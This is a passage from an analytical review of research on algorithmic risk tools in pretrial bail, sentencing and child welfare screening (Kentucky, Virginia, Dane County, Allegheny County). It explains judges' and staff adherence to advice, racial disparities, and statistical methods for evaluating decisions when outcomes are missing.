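Another check, which does not depend on the cut-off, uses the roughly 7 percent of cases that involved a misdemeanour charge and a score of 0, meaning that the defendant had no recorded risk factors. Telling a judge that such a defendant is low risk adds almost no information. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. The new prediction is unlikely to explain that rise, so it is good evidence that something else in the reform, most likely the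 recommendation, changed judges' decisions.

### Why a recommendation might change a decision

If judges already knew the defendant's risk level, a recommendation based on that level gave them no new information. Albright proposes that the recommendation reduced the blame judges could expect if a released person missed court or committed a crime.

In her model, a judge compares two risks. Requiring money bail may put someone in jail, so its risk is the chance of detention multiplied by how bad detaining a person would be for the judge. The risk of leniency is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame that would follow. The judge chooses the option with the lower risk.

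Suppose that money bail leads to detention half of the time, and that the judge counts detaining someone as a loss of 1 and a visible mistake after lenient bail as a loss of 4. The expected loss is then 0.5 for money bail and 4 times the defendant's risk for lenient bail, so the judge will require money from anyone whose risk is above 12.5 percent. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, and so halves the loss from a mistake to 2, the threshold rises to 25 percent. A defendant with a 20 percent risk now gets lenient bail, even though the facts and the prediction are the same.

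Outside the court data, the evidence for this account is anecdotal. Judges in New York City have told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that leniency can be riskier for an official who has received harsh advice than for one who has received none. Data from Kentucky can't be used to test that idea because the state's law never recommended harsh bail.

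Albright's results are strong evidence that recommendations matter for reasons beyond the predictions they convey, but weaker evidence that liability is one of those reasons. Having to give a reason for an override, even in a few words, may discourage someone making dozens of quick decisions. Some judges may also have believed that they ought to do what the legislature asked. Either of these would produce the same increase in lenient bail across low and moderate scores as liability would. Distinguishing liability from them would require evidence that judges responded more when they had more to fear from a mistake, for example shortly before a contested election.

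### Who gained from Kentucky's recommendation

Before the reform, Kentucky judges gave lenient bail to white and Black defendants at similar rates, 31 and 30 percent. In the 2024 draft, Albright repeated the difference-in-differences calculation for each group. The recommendation increased the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. In a regression on both groups together, the difference was 8 points and statistically significant.

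Differences in risk scores do not fully explain why Black defendants received lenient bail less often than white defendants after the reform. Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 compared with 5.3), but if the recommendation alone had decided bail, the gap would have been 3.3 percentage points. The actual gap was 9.3 points. A gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores, but only at scores low enough to qualify for the lenient bail recommendation.

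The same statewide result could arise even if every judge responded to the advice in the same way for both groups, so it doesn't show that individual judges followed the advice for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. Suppose one court has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the recommendation raises the rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points for both groups. A second court has 100 defendants from each group, and the recommendation raises the rate by 5 points for both. Across the two courts, the average increase is 18.5 points for white defendants and 12.5 for Black defendants.

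Albright tested this by estimating a separate response to the reform for each judge, which left a comparison between Black and white defendants before the same judge. The 8-point difference shrank by 75 percent, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Estimating a separate response for each county gave similar results. Most of the disparity therefore came from differences between judges. The recommendation's average effect was 15 points, but it was about 4 points smaller for judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher.

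Stevenson's 2018 paper also found a difference between places. Judges with more white defendants became more lenient after the reform, and once she allowed each circuit court to change in its own way, no change in racial disparities remained. The 2019 finding that The Intercept reported comes from an earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, which described two patterns. Judges in whiter counties responded more to the new default, and a given judge was more likely to override it for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one. The 2024 draft supports the first claim much better than the second. The 2024 draft's conclusion nonetheless states that judges deviate from lenient advice more often for Black defendants with identical scores. That is true of Kentucky's judges taken together, but readers could easily think it describes each judge.

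The 2024 analysis does not rule out unequal treatment by individual judges. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, less than 5 percent of defendants were Black, so many judges saw too few Black defendants for a precise comparison. The analysis also combines low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which could hide a disparity that exists only in the moderate-risk group.

It is also unclear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, where the public may scrutinise leniency more closely. She compared this explanation with others, using data on judges' experience, race and gender, their elections, local crime and past misconduct by the people they released. The relationship remained about as large but was no longer statistically significant when she accounted for whether a county was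 rural. Something else about city courts, such as heavier caseloads, could be responsible. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes consistent findings from interviews and observation that some court staff use risk scores in hearings more than others, so this kind of variation is not unique to Kentucky.

Albright's April 2025 version omits these race results without explanation and uses race only as a control variable. The revision lowered the threshold estimate but left the difference-in-differences estimate at 15 points, and the race results rest on the difference-in-differences method. Nothing in the newer version contradicts them, but they come from a superseded draft and deserve less confidence than the overall effect.

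### Virginia's sentencing tool

Judges have more reasons to depart from a risk tool in sentencing than in bail, because a sentence is also supposed to reflect what the offender deserves. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a tool that scores people convicted of certain felonies and recommends "diversion", an alternative to jail or prison, for those at low risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied how sentences changed once judges had the scores. Attributing the changes to the tool requires assuming that the relationship between risk and punishment would otherwise have stayed the same.

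The scores led judges to give longer sentences than before to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this change reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

The tool also did not noticeably reduce incarceration, one of its main purposes. The American Constitution Society brief reports that the share of defendants diverted from jail or prison was 34 percent before the reform and 33 percent afterwards. The median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion. Judges did respond to the scores, giving some people more time and others less, but an evaluator who looked only at the overall diversion rate might have concluded that they ignored them.

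The judges' leniency towards young defendants is the easiest of their departures from the advice to explain. The tool tends to rate young people as high risk because they reoffend more often, but many judges see youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. This conflict limits what the tool can achieve, since age is one of its most useful predictors and judges are reluctant to punish people for being young.

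Neither this leniency nor the harsher departures for Black defendants show what the tool changed. The racial disparity may have existed before the scores, and a judge can be more lenient to a 20-year-old than the score recommends but still harsher than before the score was available.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations. Incarceration would have fallen and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption is optimistic if judges had noticed real signs of danger that the score missed, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the simulation tentative.

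### Comparing the court studies

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63, where 1 means no difference) and slightly lower odds of reoffending (0.85). The meta-analysts rated this evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

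Their conclusion does not take Kentucky into account, since the review cites neither Stevenson's 2018 study nor any version of Albright's. A 15-point increase from 31 percent is not modest, at least as a change in the type of bail. One likely reason for the difference is how far the advice departed from existing practice. Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency far more often than judges had been granting it, whereas the Dane County judge already made most of the recommended decisions without seeing the recommendations, so the advice had much less to change.

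Another Kentucky policy removed judges from some bail decisions altogether. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, studied a programme that automatically released people without bail after arrests for low-level offences. Because release was automatic, judges could not override the policy more often for one eligible group than for another. The programme reduced the total hours that arrested people spent in jail by 43 percent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The programme covered less serious cases than House Bill 463, so their effects are not directly comparable.

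The newer studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review mostly report no effect on racial disparities. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, though it also found a shortage of good studies. The Dane County trial found no significant change in judges' error rates by race or gender. These results count against the claim that risk tools generally widen racial disparities, but they don't show that such effects are absent everywhere, partly because differences between groups are hard to measure. A study that can estimate the overall effect of advice to within 4 points either way can estimate the difference in effect between two equally large groups only to within about 8 points, and less precisely if one group is small. The Kentucky study, which found a racial difference of 8 points, used 142,000 cases.

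## Judging accuracy for each group when outcomes are missing

An evaluator who knows that advice changed a judge's decisions still has to find out whether it improved them. If a judge releases 40 more people from one group, the evaluator needs to know how many of them go on to miss court or commit a crime, and how many people still in jail would have done neither. Court records contain only the first number. A defendant who waits for trial in jail has no chance to miss a hearing, so nobody learns what that person would have done if free. Researchers call this the problem of missing outcomes, or selective labels, because the decision under study determines whose outcomes they can observe.

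### Why records of released defendants mislead

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 defendants, and in each group 300 would fail (miss court or commit a crime) if released. A judge releases 800 people from group A and 500 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 500 |
| Released and failed | 160 | 50 |
| Failure rate among those released | 20% | 10% |
| Detained, would have failed | 140 | 250 |
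| Detained, would not have failed | 60 | 250 |
| False positive rate | 9% | 36% |

The two groups are equally risky, and the judge needlessly jails four times as many people from group B as from group A. But only the first three rows would appear in court records. An evaluator with only those rows might conclude that group B is half as risky as group A, or that the judge decides group B's cases more accurately.

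The same gap in the records can distort a test of the tool. Suppose 700 people in each group would not fail if released, and the tool wrongly rates 140 of them as high risk, a false positive rate of 20 percent. The judge detains 60 of those 140 people in group A and 130 in group B. An evaluator who tests the tool on released defendants will find 80 false positives among the 640 who did not fail in group A, and 10 among 450 in group B. The apparent false positive rates are 12.5 and 2 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent for both groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that researchers validating risk tools often give too little attention to how such outcomes come to be recorded.

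Without more information, an evaluator can only give a range for each error rate. Suppose a judge releases 700 people from a group of 1,000, of whom 140 fail, and detains the other 300. Anywhere from none to all of those 300 might have behaved well if released. The false positive rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 35 percent, and the false negative rate anything from 32 to 100 percent. Such wide ranges are of little use for comparing groups.

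### What randomly providing advice can recover

A randomised trial of advice removes the need for some of the missing information. Suppose a court has 2,000 cases from one group and gives judges the tool's advice in a random 1,000 of them.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 560 | 600 | +40 |
| Released, misconduct | 140 | 160 | +20 |
| Detained | 300 | 240 | −60 |

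Let G be the number of people who would behave well if released. Since chance alone decided which cases came with advice, G is the same in both halves, apart from random variation. The judge either releases each of these people or detains them needlessly, so in each half

G = correct releases + needless detentions.

If correct releases rise by 40 and G stays the same, needless detentions must fall by 40. The evaluator can work this out without knowing what any particular detained person would have done. Releases followed by misconduct rise by 20, so by the same reasoning justified detentions fall by 20. These two decreases account for the whole drop of 60 in detentions.

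Ben-Michael and colleagues, who published this method, combine the two kinds of error by giving each a cost. If a release followed by misconduct costs 1 and a needless detention costs ℓ, the advice changes the total cost by

20 − 40ℓ.

When the errors count equally, ℓ is 1 and the weighted number of errors falls by 20. When a release followed by misconduct counts double, ℓ is 0.5 and the weighted number doesn't change. Anyone who considers such a release more than twice as bad as a needless detention should conclude that the advice made decisions worse. Someone has to choose ℓ, since a trial can supply only the 20 and the 40.

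The total number of needless detentions also can't be determined from the trial. In the example, there were at least 40 without advice, because advice removed that many, and at most 280, because at least 20 of the 300 detained people would have failed. The false positive rate without advice was therefore between 7 and 33 percent, and advice lowered it by 5 to 7 percentage points.

This limits what a trial can show about fairness. Suppose the judge follows the advice for group A, with the results above, but ignores it for group B. The evaluator knows that the advice spared 40 people in group A and nobody in group B, but cannot tell from the trial alone whether this narrowed or widened the gap between the groups. It narrowed the gap if group A began with far more needless detentions, and widened it if group A began with fewer.

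### The assumptions behind the subtraction

The method's main advantage over statistical adjustment is that researchers don't need to know everything the judge knew. It requires that cases be randomly assigned to come with or without advice, and that the advice affect defendants' behaviour only through the decision being studied.

The second requirement can fail if advice changes something other than who is detained. Suppose it prompts the judge to order regular check-ins for people who would have gone free anyway, and the check-ins prevent 20 of them from committing crimes. Correct releases rise by 20, so the formula gives 20 fewer needless detentions, even though the same people are in jail as before. Hearing about a favourable score might also change how a defendant behaves.

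Advice in one case must not influence decisions in others either. A judge who sees scores in half of the cases may learn which facts most affect them and start using those facts in the other half, which would make the advice appear to have less effect than it does. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only each defendant's first arrest, so that advice about someone's earlier case could not affect a later one. A judge could still apply lessons from one defendant's case to another's, although an earlier check of the data showed no sign of this.

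Results from one court may not apply to judges who respond to advice differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the Dane County trial to simulate judges with different levels of responsiveness.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. The tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime, and flags an elevated risk of violence. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. Separate local rules turn the scores into a recommendation.

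Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, but not odd-numbered ones, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group because only the clerk knew which number came next.

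The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court. A false positive here means requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. When someone pays cash bail and goes free, researchers can see what they did afterwards, but not what they would have done on a signature bond.

The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Of these arrests, 40 percent involved white men, 39 percent non-white men, 13 percent white women and 8 percent non-white women. Imai and colleagues give counts from an early version of the data, and the method above applies directly to those counts.

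| | Without advice (943 cases) | With advice (948 cases) | Change per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 | +7 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 | −11 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 | +4 |

With the advice, needless cash bail fell by an estimated 7 cases per 1,000 and releases followed by a new crime fell by about 11, so the estimated overall error rate fell by 1.7 percentage points. The margin of error on that figure is about 7 points either way, so the data are compatible with a sizeable improvement, no change or moderate harm.

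Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for recorded facts about each case. They found no significant change in the overall error rate or in either kind of error. The advice also did not make the judge significantly better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The results for each racial and gender group were not significant either. For race, the unadjusted margin of error is about 10 points within each group and about 15 points for the difference between them, so the advice could have helped one group considerably more than the other without producing a significant difference in this sample.

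The effect on the decisions themselves is easier to estimate, because no outcomes are missing. The counts in Imai and colleagues give these rates.

| Share given a signature bond | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white defendants | 73% (325 of 447) | 74% (325 of 441) |
| White defendants | 77% (380 of 496) | 75% (380 of 507) |
| Women | 79% (155 of 196) | 84% (171 of 204) |
| Men | 74% (550 of 747) | 72% (534 of 744) |

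The racial gap shrank slightly and the gender gap roughly doubled, from 5 points to 12, but both changes could be due to chance. Imai and colleagues then compared defendants whom they estimated to be equally risky. Advice increased the gender gap in this comparison, and the increase was significant when they defined risk as violent crime and looked at people who were not already safe to release. They found no significant effect on racial differences, which they tested only among men because the sample contained few women.

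The gender finding is suggestive at best. Sorting defendants by risk requires assuming that the records include everything the judge knew that was relevant to the defendants' behaviour, but defence lawyers sometimes told the judge unrecorded facts about a defendant's job or family. When the researchers allowed for such facts, the estimates for women became much more uncertain.

### The final report and the limits of bail

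The trial's final results appeared in January 2024, after a two-year follow-up, and Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise them in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The advice moved judges' decisions slightly toward what it recommended. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the judge had the scores, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. Most of those who lost a signature bond got cash bail of $500 or less.

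These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New crimes occurred in 28 percent of cases with advice and 27 percent without. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness, though the summary does not explain how they measured fairness. Before these findings were available, the county planned to print assessments for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

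Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have distinguished poorly between defendants, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also change few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter condition such as low cash bail.

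The second explanation shows a weakness in the usual definition of a correct decision. If someone would commit a crime after release on a signature bond, the standard method counts cash bail as correct, even if that person would pay the bail and commit the same crime. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) address this in *Triage Score* by considering what each person would do under both decisions. Cash bail prevents misconduct by some defendants, makes no difference to others, and may cause misconduct by people who would otherwise have behaved well. A "triage score" can assign bail a different value in each case.

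Considering both decisions requires stronger assumptions, because no one can observe the same person with and without bail. The researchers use a second randomised trial, in four Utah counties, where those assumptions are more believable. Judges there made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained its contents, including the arresting officer's account.

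In the 9,855 Utah cases, judges were much harsher than the tool, whereas Dane County's judge was more lenient than it. The Utah judges released about 20 percent of the people the tool recommended for release without bail when they didn't have its advice, and about 28 percent when they did. So a finding that advice barely changed outcomes in Wisconsin is a poor guide to the same tool's effect elsewhere.

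### Comparing the judge with the tool alone

Judges made every decision in the Dane County trial, but researchers can calculate what the tool would have recommended in each case. When the tool and the judge agree, their errors are the same, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. The outcomes of some of those cases are known.

In the 943 cases without advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so their behaviour on a signature bond is on record. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash from people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and how they would have behaved on one is unknown.

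Suppose 60 of the 195 committed a new crime and 135 did not. The tool would have required needless bail from those 135 people. Even if all 89 of the others would have behaved well and the tool had spared them bail, it would still have produced 46 more cases of needless bail than the judge. Its total number of errors is less certain. Among the 195, the tool would have made 135 errors but avoided the judge's 60 mistaken releases, a net increase of 75 errors. The 89 unknown cases could lower or raise that figure by up to 89, so the tool might make anywhere from 14 fewer errors than the judge to 164 more.

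Ben-Michael and colleagues make this calculation with the actual outcomes and narrow the range by combining both halves of the trial. With new crime as the outcome, the tool alone would have produced significantly more needless cash bail than the judge. The same was true among non-white defendants, for whom the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher. For white defendants, the comparison was inconclusive. Making the judge follow every recommendation would have equalized adherence in this court, but it would probably have harmed non-white defendants.

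The judge's decisions were clearly preferable to the tool's if a needless bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the evidence was inconclusive, and no ratio the researchers tried clearly favoured the tool. In an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the threshold was 1.63 when the outcome was a missed court date but 0.35 when it was a violent crime, which few defendants committed.

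The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the tool's inputs. In every group, it too required more needless bail than the judge did. This result is weak evidence about newer models or models with access to the full case file.

Finally, they looked for a simple rule for when to show the judge the tool's advice. The best rule they found shows the advice only for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. They estimated that it would lower the error rate by only 1 percentage point.

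### Using randomly assigned judges

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge receives a similar mix of defendants. Differences in release rates therefore come from the judges rather than their caseloads. Researchers can use these differences to estimate the false positive rate itself for each group, which an experiment on algorithmic advice cannot do.

Calculating a group's error rates requires only one missing number, the share of the group who would fail if everyone were released. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 Black defendants, of whom 140 fail and 560 do not. If 30 percent of all 1,000 would fail, then 700 would not, and the judge releases 560 of those 700, or 80 percent. The judge detains the other 20 percent, which is the false positive rate.

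Randomly assigned judges help estimate that average. Suppose that among Black defendants, judges who release 70 percent see a 20 percent failure rate among those released, while judges who release 85 percent see a 25 percent rate. The rate rises because more lenient judges release riskier people. Extending a straight line through these two points to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimated failure rate of 30 percent if everyone were released.

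Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this approach in the New York City study that attributed two-thirds of the racial difference in release rates to judges' decisions. They compared white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning both would fail if released or both would not. The invented figures below, for 1,000 defendants of each race, show how the comparison works.

| | White | Black |
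|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 700 |
| Released and failed | 140 | 140 |
| Would fail if all were released | 250 | 300 |
| Release rate among those who would not fail | 88% | 80% |
| Release rate among those who would fail | 56% | 47% |

The overall gap in release rates is 10 points. The gap is 8 points among people who would not fail and about 9 among those who would. Weighting these by the share of all defendants in each category gives an average of 8.4 points. Most of the 10-point gap therefore arises because the judge treats people with equal misconduct potential differently, and the rest comes from the difference in average risk.

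This measure can show a gap even without deliberate prejudice, as when a judge relies on something that looks neutral, such as housing, and so detains more Black defendants who would have behaved well. To study adherence, an evaluator could make the same comparison separately among people the tool recommended for release.

The result depends on the extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone. If the true failure rate for Black defendants in the example were 35 percent rather than 30, the average gap would be 6.1 points instead of 8.4. The researcher has to extrapolate less when the most lenient judges release more defendants. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) reanalyzes the New York data using a method that gives a range for the racial disparity without assuming a particular shape for the line.

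### Do judges' overrides beat the algorithm?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used random assignment to test overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Judges there responded to the tool's recommendations but often departed from them, for people rated low risk and high risk alike.

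A simple comparison of failure rates would confuse skill with strictness, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 70 percent with the lowest scores. On this test, a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by choosing different people to release, not by releasing more or fewer.

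Some people with low scores have no outcome because the judge detained them. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated the average failure rate for everyone with a score at or below a given cut-off by extrapolating across judges, as in the New York study. They repeated this for many cut-offs to match the judges' different release rates.

Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random choices. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The results were similar across defendants of different races and ages, and they held under different extrapolation methods or definitions of misconduct.

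The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar kinds of cases, so an adherence rate would not have identified them. They differed from the other judges in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, but this did not improve their accuracy.

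These results may be consistent with those from Dane County, where the tool did worse than the judge, because a tool can rank people better than most judges and still make worse recommendations if its threshold is too strict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Dane County comparison used the tool's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judge's decisions, so much of the tool's disadvantage could come from where the county set its threshold.

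Their conclusion also assumes that only misconduct matters. That assumption is reasonable here because the law in this city directed judges to consider only facts relevant to the risk of misconduct. It would be harder to defend in sentencing.

### Why average outcomes do not reveal bias at the margin

An evaluator might try a simpler test of overrides, which economists call an outcome test. It compares the recorded outcomes of people the judge released even though the tool recommended detention. If those from group B fail less often than those from group A, perhaps the judge required more reassurance before releasing someone from group B.

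The logic applies to the riskiest people the judge is willing to release. If the judge releases people from group A with up to a 30 percent chance of failing but sets a limit of 20 percent for group B, the standard is harsher for group B. The average failure rate among everyone released against the advice also reflects people well below these limits, so it can make the standard for group B look harsher or more lenient than it is.

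Suppose the judge applies a 30 percent limit to both groups and releases 100 people from each against the tool's advice.

| | Group A | Group B, same limit | Group B, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk the judge accepts | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| People released with a 10% risk | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| People released with a 20% risk | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| People released with a 30% risk | 20 | 80 | 0 |
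| Average failure rate | 14% | 26% | 14% |

When the judge applies the same limit to both groups, group B's average failure rate is much higher only because more of the people released from group B are close to the limit. The difference looks like favouritism. When the judge applies a stricter limit to group B, the average failure rates are equal and the judge looks fair, despite refusing to release people from group B at a level of risk that the judge accepts for group A.

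When cases are randomly assigned to judges, an evaluator can estimate the failure rate among people near the margin of release. Suppose one judge releases 700 of 1,000 people and 140 fail, while a slightly more lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 720 and 148 fail. The lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to 8 extra failures, so people at the margin failed at a rate of about 40 percent, twice the stricter judge's average. An evaluator can repeat this for each group and compare the results.

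That calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, plus 20 more. If the two judges disagree about who is dangerous, they may release quite different people, and the 8 extra failures can't be attributed to 20 particular people. Angelova and colleagues point out that the assumption effectively requires judges to be equally skilled at predicting misconduct, and the judges in the city they studied clearly were not. Their method avoids this assumption because it extrapolates to the average risk of a whole group, which does not require judges to agree on the order in which they would release people.

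## Comparing the tool, the staff and the two together in child welfare

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced an algorithmic tool at its child maltreatment hotline in August 2016. Researchers have since compared three ways of choosing which families to investigate: staff deciding alone, staff deciding with the tool, and the tool deciding alone. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so researchers have to simulate those decisions. One team found that staff narrowed a racial gap in the tool's advice. Another found that the tool narrowed a racial gap in the staff's decisions. The two findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

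### How the Allegheny tool works

The county must investigate every allegation that meets state law's definition of abuse. For most other reports, mainly of neglect, a hotline worker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool informs only these discretionary decisions.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the tool that the county used until November 2018. Its two models drew on county records of earlier reports, crime, public benefits and behavioural health care. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model gave every child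 a score from 1 to 20, but staff saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If one sibling scored 1 and 15 on the two models and another scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. Larger families therefore had more chances to receive a high score.

The tool labelled scores of 15 to 20 "high risk". A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though supervisors could override this by documenting a reason. They declined to investigate 21 percent of the children in this category.

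Later versions of the tool predict only foster care. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the county also set a default of not investigating low-scoring families without young children, though staff can override it without a supervisor's approval. The tool does not use race as an input, and the investigators who visit families do not see the score.

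### Following the tool alone

To simulate the tool deciding alone, Cheng and colleagues assumed that the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. In April 2022, county employees told them that their data contained errors, such as one identification number covering several children, and sent a corrected file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with that file in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The results below count a child once for each report.

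| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool, same period | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Staff investigated a smaller share of children of both races than the tool alone would have, by 18 percentage points for Black children and 7 for white children.

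The simulated figures depend on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because, in their original data, it produced an overall investigation rate close to the real one. But in the corrected data, relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated 47 percent. So the contrast between 17.9 and 7.1 points may partly reflect how many children would be investigated, not just which ones.

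That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tool's gap was wider than the staff's at other cut-offs too. If the county had investigated only children in the mandatory category, the rates would have been 32.5 percent for Black children and 20.8 percent for white children, a gap of 11.7 points. With a cut-off of 10, the gap would have been 13.9 points.

### How staff narrowed the gap

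Staff narrowed the gap, but the totals in the original paper suggest that they didn't do so by rejecting the tool's harsh advice more often for Black children. These totals come from the uncorrected data, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Children the tool rated high risk | 71% | 51% |
| High-risk children whom staff investigated | 69% | 65% |
| Other children whom staff investigated | 45% | 40% |
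| All children whom staff investigated | 62% | 53% |

At every rating the tool gave, staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black children than white children. Cheng and colleagues report that, against the tool's advice, staff declined to investigate 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children. But the tool rated a much larger share of Black children high risk, so staff had more advice to reject. Among children rated high risk, staff declined to investigate 31 percent of Black children and 35 percent of white children.

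The overall gap shrank because staff departed from the tool so often for everyone. On average they investigated about 67 percent of high-risk children and 42 percent of the others, a difference of 25 points. If staff had applied those two rates to both races, the tool's 20-point gap in high-risk ratings would have led to a gap in investigations of only

0.20 × 25 = 5 points.

The actual gap in these data was 9 points. The other 4 points came from staff investigating Black children more often within each category. Staff could therefore produce a much smaller gap than the tool and still follow its advice unevenly, in the direction expected from selective adherence.

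The 4 points do not prove unequal treatment, because both categories cover a wide range of scores. Among children rated high risk, 52 percent of Black children and 44 percent of white children were in the mandatory category. The simulation also uses corrected scores, which sometimes differed from the scores staff saw.

### What staff said about the tool

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine hotline workers and four supervisors. Nine of the thirteen thought the tool scored families too high when they had a long history with public agencies, and too low when they did not. One worker pointed out that a family with private insurance sees private therapists, whose records the county never receives. Black families tend to have more contact with public agencies, so a worker who discounts that history will lower the investigation rate more for Black children than for others,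 even without considering race.

In one case the researchers watched, a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a child already in custody. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave it a score of 20. The worker wanted to close the report because an investigation would have served no purpose. In another case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine for the second time. The tool recommended against investigating, and the worker decided to override it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a co-author's account of the same visits, describes a worker who read parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse and considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant.

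Most staff said they did not base decisions on a family's race. Five workers did consider it when judging whether the person making the report might be biased. These explanations are plausible, but staff gave them three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a later version of the tool. The explanations also cannot show how much of the smaller gap came from staff correcting the tool's errors and how much would have resulted from disagreeing with it often for any reason.

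### Whether the smaller gap meant better decisions

A county that chose which families to investigate by lottery would have no racial gap, apart from chance, but would miss many children in danger. To judge whether staff improved on the tool, Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened.

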